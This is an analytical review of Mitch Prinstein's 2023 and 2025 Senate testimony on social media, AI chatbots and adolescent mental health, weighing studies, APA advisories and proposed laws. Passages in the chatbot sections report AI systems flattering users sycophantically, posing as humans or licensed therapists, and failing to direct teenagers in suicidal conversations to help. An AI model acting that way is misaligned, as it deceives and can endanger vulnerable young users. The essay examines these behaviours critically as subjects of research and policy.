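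Evidence that social media alters brain development is mixed. *Navigating the Algorithm*, a review of social media and adolescent mental health, contrasts the Maza study with others that found no effect of screen use on how the brain's activity is organised. Achterberg, Becht and colleagues (2022), in *Longitudinal associations between social media use, mental well-being and structural brain development*, found that heavier users started with a thicker cortex in parts of the prefrontal area, and that some regions then thinned faster. Some thinning is normal in adolescence. Lower well-being was linked to differences in the cortex's surface area, not to the differences in thickness found in heavier users.

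Other psychologists doubt that adolescents in general lack self-control. Daniel Romer, Valerie Reyna and Theodore Satterthwaite argue in *Beyond Stereotypes of Adolescent Risk Taking* (2017) that much adolescent risk-taking is exploration, from which young people learn, and that poor impulse control is a problem for a minority. The age of 25 is also only a rough marker, because brain development has no clear end point. Treated as a strict cutoff, it would justify protecting adults in their early twenties from Instagram as well as 12-year-olds. Slow brain development may be a reason for caution with young people, but a legislature can't use it to determine where to set an age limit.

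### The APA's advisory and report

In May 2023 the APA issued its first health advisory on adolescents' social media use. Prinstein co-chaired the expert panel that wrote it, and Nesi was a member. The panel started from the premise that social media is not inherently beneficial or harmful to young people. In most cases, it wrote, the effects depend on "adolescents' own personal and psychological characteristics and social circumstances" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2023).

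The panel recommended that platforms fit their features to a child's stage of development, that adults supervise use closely between about 10 and 14, and that teenagers get training in using social media before they start. It also advised parents to make sure that social media didn't cut into sleep or exercise, and to watch for signs that a child couldn't stop. This advice is noticeably calmer than Prinstein's Senate testimony three months earlier, when he had only a few minutes to speak and naturally led with the dangers. The two are consistent, though, because he had made similar concessions in his written statement.

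The Washington Times reported that the APA's advocacy arm also worked with senators on the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that would require platforms to prevent harm to minors and let users opt out of algorithmic recommendations. The association was therefore supporting a particular response to the evidence while advising the public on it.

In early 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Judiciary Committee that there was no link between social media and poor mental health in young people, and the company pointed reporters to the APA's balanced advisory as support. Psychologists objected to this in The Hill's *Zuckerberg claims social media isn't harmful to mental health*. The advisory doesn't support Zuckerberg's claim, because if the effects vary from one teenager to another, some teenagers may well be harmed.

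Three months later, the American Psychological Association (2024) published a more pointed report on platform features, intended to help with policy and safety standards. The APA concluded that endless scrolling and push notifications were "particularly risky" for young people, who find it harder than adults to stop. Prinstein told NBC News that platforms "seem to be designed to keep kids engaged for as long as possible" (*Psychology group says infinite scrolling, other social media features particularly risky*). A focus on features makes sense for regulators, who can require a company to switch off autoplay far more easily than they can change how teenagers treat each other. But most of the available research measured time or frequency of use, so there was less direct evidence on individual features than the report's confidence might suggest.

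### How strong is the evidence of harm?

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, is one of the best-known sceptics. In a 2020 review, Odgers and Michaeline Jensen found that most studies of digital technology and adolescent mental health reported small or inconsistent associations, and that few could show cause. Odgers made the argument more sharply in a 2024 *Nature* review of Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*, a bestseller that blames smartphones and social media for a collapse in teenagers' mental health. Odgers argued that when studies do find a link over time, it is often because troubled teenagers turn to social media more.

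Prinstein, Nesi and Telzer had replied to the 2020 review in a commentary. They accepted that research on total screen time had reached its limits and called for studies of what particular teenagers do online. This is reasonable, because an average near zero can hide benefits for some young people and harm to others. But this approach also makes the claim of harm harder to refute, unless researchers say in advance who is vulnerable and to what.

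In 2024, Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, published a meta-analysis of 27 experiments, many of which asked people to cut down on social media. He found that the average effect on mental health was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that the analysis mixed breaks of a day or less with breaks of several weeks, and that people who stayed off for at least a week tended to feel better. Most of the participants were adults. And if Nesi and Prinstein are right that social media changes the whole setting, an experiment in which one person logs off misses part of the effect, because that person's friends are still online, making plans without them.

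Newer longitudinal studies have had mixed results. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children for three years from the age of 9 or 10. When a child's social media use rose above its usual level, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. Odgers describes the opposite order. Qiqi Cheng and colleagues (2025), however, followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 in Greater Manchester and found no sign that more time on social media led to more anxiety or depression later.

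Both of those studies relied on what young people reported about their own use. *Within-Person Fluctuations in Objective Smartphone Use and Emotional Processes During Adolescence* instead used recorded phone pickups, the measure behind Prinstein's figure of 100 a day. Teenagers picked up their phones for social media less often after a month in which they had felt better than usual. But more social media pickups than usual did not predict worse moods, either that month or the next. *Momentary Mood and Affiliation Following Social Interactions in the Digital Age* also found only weak correlations between older adolescents' phone time and their mental health. These adolescents mostly enjoyed online contact with others, though it may have left them feeling less happy and less included than meeting in person.

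Prinstein's concession about screen time has held up better than his figures for it. On this evidence, time on social media seems unlikely to have a large average effect, though a smaller one is possible. Some teenagers may still be seriously harmed by bullying, content that promotes self-harm, or nights without sleep.

### Stricter limits, or fewer

Some advocates thought the hearing already had all the evidence it needed. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, described social media in his written testimony as "a vast uncontrolled experiment on our children" (Golin, 2023). He wanted to make companies liable for the effects of their designs and to ban advertising that uses minors' data. Senator Josh Hawley went further, proposing to keep everyone under 16 off social media and have companies verify users' ages.

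Prinstein had doubts about an age limit of 16. He told the committee that a limit works only if platforms can enforce it, and that a 16-year-old's brain still isn't mature. Many Americans also start to drive at 16, so he said it might be "short sighted" to give them unrestricted access to risky content at the same age. Supporters of a limit could answer that it would still help 12-year-olds, even if social media remained unsafe at 16. In December 2025, Australia began requiring the major platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts.

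Others feared that the proposed laws would hurt the people they were meant to protect. On the day of the hearing, Fight for the Future's *Statement* (2023) warned that the Kids Online Safety Act could cut LGBTQ+ teenagers off from online communities and expose them to surveillance. Linda Charmaraman (2023), who studies young people and media at Wellesley College, urged the committee to consider social media's positive effects too. Prinstein shared part of this concern and had asked senators to preserve online spaces that give marginalised young people support and health information, while requiring warnings on hateful and dangerous content. His request leaves open who would decide which content to preserve and which to label, and Fight for the Future expected some state attorneys general to make such decisions in ways that would harm transgender teenagers.

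The Senate passed the bill in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. In February 2026 Prinstein sent a committee of the Kansas Legislature (2026) a statement that he had largely adapted from his 2023 and 2025 Senate testimony and that included a section on phones in schools. He wrote that very few regulations or guardrails had followed, "yet new risks have emerged".

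## The case against unregulated AI chatbots for young people: the 2025 Senate testimony and after

In January 2025, the APA urged the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to act on chatbots that pose as mental health professionals. Prinstein wrote in his Senate testimony that September, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), that the association had also asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to investigate. One of the products at issue was Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, including one that called itself a psychologist and had taken part in millions of chats.

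Later in 2025 the APA issued a health advisory on AI and adolescents. Prinstein summarised its central message as being that AI systems designed for adults are unsuitable for young people and need safeguards that fit young people's stage of development. This position is firmer than the neutral premise of the APA's 2023 advisory on social media.

### The hearing of 16 September 2025

Prinstein, by then the APA's chief of psychology, spoke last of five witnesses before a Judiciary subcommittee. Three of the others were parents who had sued AI companies. Two of the parents had lost teenage sons to suicide after long exchanges with chatbots, and the third had a son in residential treatment. Their accounts explain the hearing's urgency, but a hearing can't establish what part a chatbot played in a death or how common such cases are.

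The other expert, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, described tests of Meta's chatbot using accounts posing as 14-year-olds. Even when the messages clearly referred to suicide, only about one in five conversations led to appropriate help, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025).

Prinstein argued that chatbots add two dangers to those of social media. First, AI is often invisible. Teenagers know when they are using Instagram, but they may not know when a program has written a message or is shaping a conversation. Second, many parents have never tried a companion chatbot, meaning one designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Most parents do use social media, so they have some idea of what their children see there.

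Invisibility is more of a problem when companies build AI into other products than with companion apps, which a teenager has to open as deliberately as Instagram. The point about parents has better support. Torney told senators that three in four teenagers had used AI companions, while only 37% of parents knew their children were using AI. One of the mothers took months to discover the conversations, even though she had set screen-time limits and parental controls and her son had no social media. This difference may shrink as more parents use chatbots themselves.

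### The argument

Prinstein argued mainly that chatbots deprive teenagers of practice at getting on with people, because hours with a chatbot replace time with people. Teenagers learn empathy and compromise from disagreements and misunderstandings with friends, which a chatbot that agrees with everything doesn't provide. In his account, teenagers rejected by their peers retreat to the chatbot, get even less practice and meet more rejection. Some bots also pretend to be human or claim to be therapists, so teenagers trust them more than they should. He also repeated his 2023 argument about teenagers' craving for approval and weak self-control.

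The evidence was new, and Prinstein noted in his testimony that several of the papers he cited were preprints or preliminary data. In *"Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots" Questions for the Record* (2025), his written answers to senators, he said that only longitudinal research could replace "theory-based predictions" with hard evidence. But he didn't think Congress should wait, because decades of research on adolescents already showed where the risks lay.

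### Do chatbots take time away from friends?

That older research supports the idea that peers matter, although Prinstein's source for the list of adult benefits, from higher salaries to longer lives, is his own book *Popular*. It is harder to establish that chatbots displace time with peers. Prinstein wrote that every hour with a chatbot is an hour in which teenagers aren't developing social skills with people. This is true, but it matters only if they would otherwise have spent that hour with people, rather than watching television or lying awake.

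The testimony relied on two unpublished manuscripts from UNC, both led by the psychologist Anne Maheux. Both came out in 2026, so readers can now check them. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) used a parental monitoring app to record the AI apps on the devices of 6,488 young people. Prinstein had told the Senate that more than half of American adolescents over 13 used generative AI. In this sample, 42% of those aged 13 and 14 did, and 50% of those aged 15 to 17. Some national surveys give higher figures.

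The time they spent fits his argument less well. The median user spent about 11 seconds a day on AI apps, too little to displace anything, and the mean was 2.4 minutes. The heaviest users spent over 40 minutes, which could matter if it replaced time with friends. These figures cover only children's own devices, in families that had chosen to monitor them, and the data end in April 2025, so they may well understate current use. But they are consistent with Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, in which 80% of the teenagers who used AI companions said they spent more time with real friends than with the companions.

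Prinstein also cited preliminary data that companion apps make up over 40% of the AI apps children use. This figure counts apps, so it shows little about what children do with them. Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026) studied use more directly in *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, analysing what 3,363 young people typed. They treated everything one person typed into one app in one day as a unit and sorted the units by theme, allowing more than one theme per unit.

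| Theme | Share of units |
|---|---|
| Using AI as a tool, for example for homework | 62% |
| Violence | 15% |
| Sexual role-play | 15% |
| General role-play | 9% |
| Romantic role-play | 8% |
| Friend-like conversation | 6% |

Friendship, the use that worries Prinstein most, is fairly rare in the study. Sexual and violent exchanges are more common, especially among younger users, and young people typed more on days that included them. Parents and senators talked about sexual conversations at length, but Prinstein's prepared testimony barely mentions them. The study leaves out the chatbots inside Snapchat and Meta's apps, where some casual chat presumably takes place. Some of its authors work for Aura, which sells the monitoring app, so the study does not fully meet Prinstein's request that Congress fund research free of conflicts of interest.

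### Agreement without friction

Chatbots do tend towards sycophancy, agreeing with and flattering their users. Developers train them partly on which answers people prefer, and people often prefer answers that validate them. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review of research up to that September.

The effect of flattery on teenagers is less clear. Prinstein called chatbots "disproportionally powerful for teens" and cited a preprint on sycophancy by Myra Cheng and colleagues, but Cheng's team had measured how flattering chatbots' answers were, not how teenagers reacted to them. Nagata and colleagues describe more direct evidence that after a single interaction with a sycophantic chatbot, people were more convinced they were right and less willing to accept responsibility in a conflict with someone else.

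This is close to the harm Prinstein has in mind, though he is concerned with years of failing to learn compromise rather than a single conversation. In his answers to senators, he proposed a useful experiment in which adolescents would work through a disagreement with either a person or an agreeable chatbot, and researchers would then compare how well they solved problems and handled their emotions.

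Some young people also use chatbots to prepare for conversations with people, such as by asking how to tell their parents about a bad grade. In the Common Sense survey, 39% of companion users said they had applied social skills practised with AI in real life. They may be overestimating the benefit, but young people can evidently use chatbots to practise social interaction as well as to avoid it. Developers could also train chatbots to disagree more, so this part of the argument applies to current products, not to every possible chatbot.

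### Loneliness and the retreat to bots

Prinstein told the Senate that cross-sectional research with adolescents "consistently" linked AI companionship to greater loneliness and worse mental health. His source was the second UNC manuscript, which Maheux, Maes and Buck (2026) have since published as *Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Lives of Young Adults*. It was a single cross-sectional study of young adults, so it can't establish a consistent pattern among adolescents. Participants who used AI for social and emotional support were more depressed and anxious, but this use was linked to loneliness only among men. Those who used AI to learn and explore were less depressed, anxious and lonely than others.

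A later Canadian study did look at young people, in grades 4 to 12 in Ontario. Those who sought emotional support from AI tended to have more emotional problems, and loneliness didn't account for the link, according to Medical Dialogues' *Seeking emotional support from generative AI may signal psychological distress in kids*. This study was also cross-sectional, so it can't show whether using chatbots makes children unhappy or unhappy children turn to chatbots.

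The best evidence on the order of events favours the first explanation. For *AI Technology Panic* (2024), Shunsen Huang and colleagues followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, partly because distressed teenagers used it to escape and to find company, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later. This supports the part of Prinstein's cycle in which struggling teenagers retreat to bots, but not the part in which the bots leave them worse off. However, this is only one study, and the researchers measured dependence on AI in general, not on companion chatbots.

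In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that adults felt less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot, by about as much as after talking to another person. In a four-week trial of 981 adults by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025), those who used a chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and socialised less with people. Fang's team assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so loneliness could have driven the heavy use. Chatbots could also relieve loneliness after a conversation but cause harm over years, which nobody has had time to measure in teenagers.

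### Bots that pose as people or therapists

There is good evidence that chatbots misrepresent themselves, but poor evidence of how widespread the problem is. Prinstein gave the example of a bot that ends a chat by claiming its parents are calling it to dinner. He also said that most states restrict the title "psychologist" to people with a licence but let anyone use "therapist". A teenager who reads that a chatbot is a therapist may assume it has qualifications that even a human using that title may lack.

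Prinstein said he had seen no data on how many young people used chatbots as therapy, but college students had told him that almost everyone they knew did. Two months later, McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) published a national estimate in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*. Of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21, 13.1% had asked AI for advice when sad, angry or nervous, rising to 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21, as reported in HealthDay's *13 Percent of US Teens, Young Adults Use Generative AI* (2025). By June 2026, a newer study had put the figure at nearly one in five, according to ICT&Health's *One in five teens use AI for mental health support* (2026), which is a lot of young people but far fewer than the students had described.

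Open Minds' *Adolescents Are Using Generative AI For Mental Health Advice* reports that 92.7% of users in McBain's survey called the advice somewhat or very helpful. A sycophantic chatbot would probably get good ratings even for bad advice, so this doesn't show that the advice was sound. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) announced research in which reactions were more mixed among young people who reported mental health struggles, 12% of whom used AI for support.

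### Do teenagers trust AI more than their parents?

Prinstein wrote that, according to emerging research, children and adolescents are more likely to confide in AI than in trusted adults, and more likely to trust what AI tells them than what parents and teachers tell them. At the hearing, he repeated the claim about trust, saying that science had shown this of "many youths". The two sources in his footnote don't support the claim about trust.

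He lists the first as a 2024 article by Maes, Maheux and Telzer on social media and mental health, with a volume and article number in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior*. That article number belongs to a paper about the metaverse, and the bibliographic index dblp's *Computers in Human Behavior, Volume 156* (2024) lists no article by those three. Judging by its title, the cited article also wouldn't have been about trust in AI.

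Prinstein attributes the second source to Masten and Cicchetti, but its link leads to a Stanford brief by Delaney and Chen (2025), *Developmental Considerations and Practical Recommendations for Parents and Early Childhood Educators*. The brief covers children from birth to age 8 and does not compare trust in AI with trust in parents.

The claim may still be true of some teenagers. In the Common Sense survey, a third of companion users had discussed something important with AI instead of a person. But half of all the teenagers surveyed said they didn't trust information or advice from AI companions.

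Delaney and Chen are also more hopeful than Prinstein about AI toys, the other subject he wanted to "sound the alarm" about. He fears that a talking teddy bear could interfere with a toddler's attachment to parents, and that companies will use such toys to collect data from families' homes, though he acknowledged that well-designed toys might do some good. Delaney and Chen advise against voice-only devices before the age of three, but think robot toys can help young children learn if an adult joins in. Prinstein's statement that almost half of young children interact with AI daily refers to voice assistants, not chatbots in toys.

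### A repeat of the social media dispute?

Much of this resembles the argument over social media, with cross-sectional links, low average use and a worrying minority of users. Huang and colleagues chose the word "panic" for their title and concluded that alarm about teenagers' dependence on AI was premature. Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, had described the pattern in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). Each new technology alarms the public, researchers start from scratch, and by the time they have good evidence the public has moved on to the next technology.

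Prinstein draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He told senators that the country had failed to act decisively on social media as it emerged and that children were suffering as a result. Orben's account gives him some support, since waiting for conclusive studies means regulating too late, but it also gives reason to doubt that alarm about a technology is evidence of harm. A rule that stops an obvious deception and imposes little burden probably needs less proof than one that takes a useful product away from millions of teenagers.

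### What Prinstein asked Congress to do

His recommendations fall into four groups:

- Rules for chatbots: a ban on posing as a licensed professional, persistent reminders that the user is talking to AI, openness about training data, and a qualified human involved in high-stakes uses such as mental health care.
- Protection of minors: independent testing before release, the safest settings by default, limits on manipulative features, and lessons about AI in schools.
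- Research: sustained federal funding for independent longitudinal studies, with access to companies' data.
- Privacy: a ban on selling minors' data, legal protection against deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people), and safeguards for data from which AI could infer someone's mental state.

The ban on false credentials has the strongest case, because the objection to presenting an unlicensed program as licensed doesn't depend on long-term research. Torney went further than Prinstein and asked that minors have no access to AI companions.

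Prinstein also told senators that the problem was how the products work, "not the content". He had made the same distinction about social media, and it matters legally because AI companies have argued in court that the Constitution protects chatbots' output as speech. But the distinction is harder to apply to chatbots, because a chatbot's flattery is part of the text it writes, while a social media platform can hide like counts without changing the posts.

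In a written answer to Senator Cory Booker, Prinstein said that parental controls do not go far enough. He said that parents who have never used these products lack the experience to supervise their children's use of them. The main problem, he added, is the design, because parents can limit the hours a child spends with a chatbot but cannot turn off its tendency to agree with the child. He therefore wanted the law to require developers to change the design.

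He also suggested that companies watch for signs of over-reliance, such as late-night sessions or returning to the bot after every quarrel, and give parents a general summary. This is hard to reconcile with his demands for privacy, since a company can't detect such patterns without analysing a teenager's most personal conversations.

Booker also asked about forced arbitration, a contract term that sends disputes to a private process instead of a court. One of the mothers had said that Character.AI used it against her family. Prinstein declined to judge, saying the legal mechanism was outside his expertise as a psychologist.

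### After the hearing

The APA followed the hearing with another health advisory in November 2025, warning people not to rely on chatbots and wellness apps in place of professional mental health care. Prinstein also made his case to Kansas legislators in a February 2026 statement.

In October 2025, California passed a law requiring companion chatbots to remind minors at least every three hours that they are talking to AI and should take a break. Prinstein had asked for something similar. That November, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

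The federal response began five days before the hearing, when the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. Such orders gather information but impose no new rules. In Congress, Senator Durbin used the hearing to announce the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI companies over harm their systems cause. In October 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act. It includes the disclosures Prinstein wanted, but would also make companies verify users' ages and keep minors off AI companions, a step he had not recommended.
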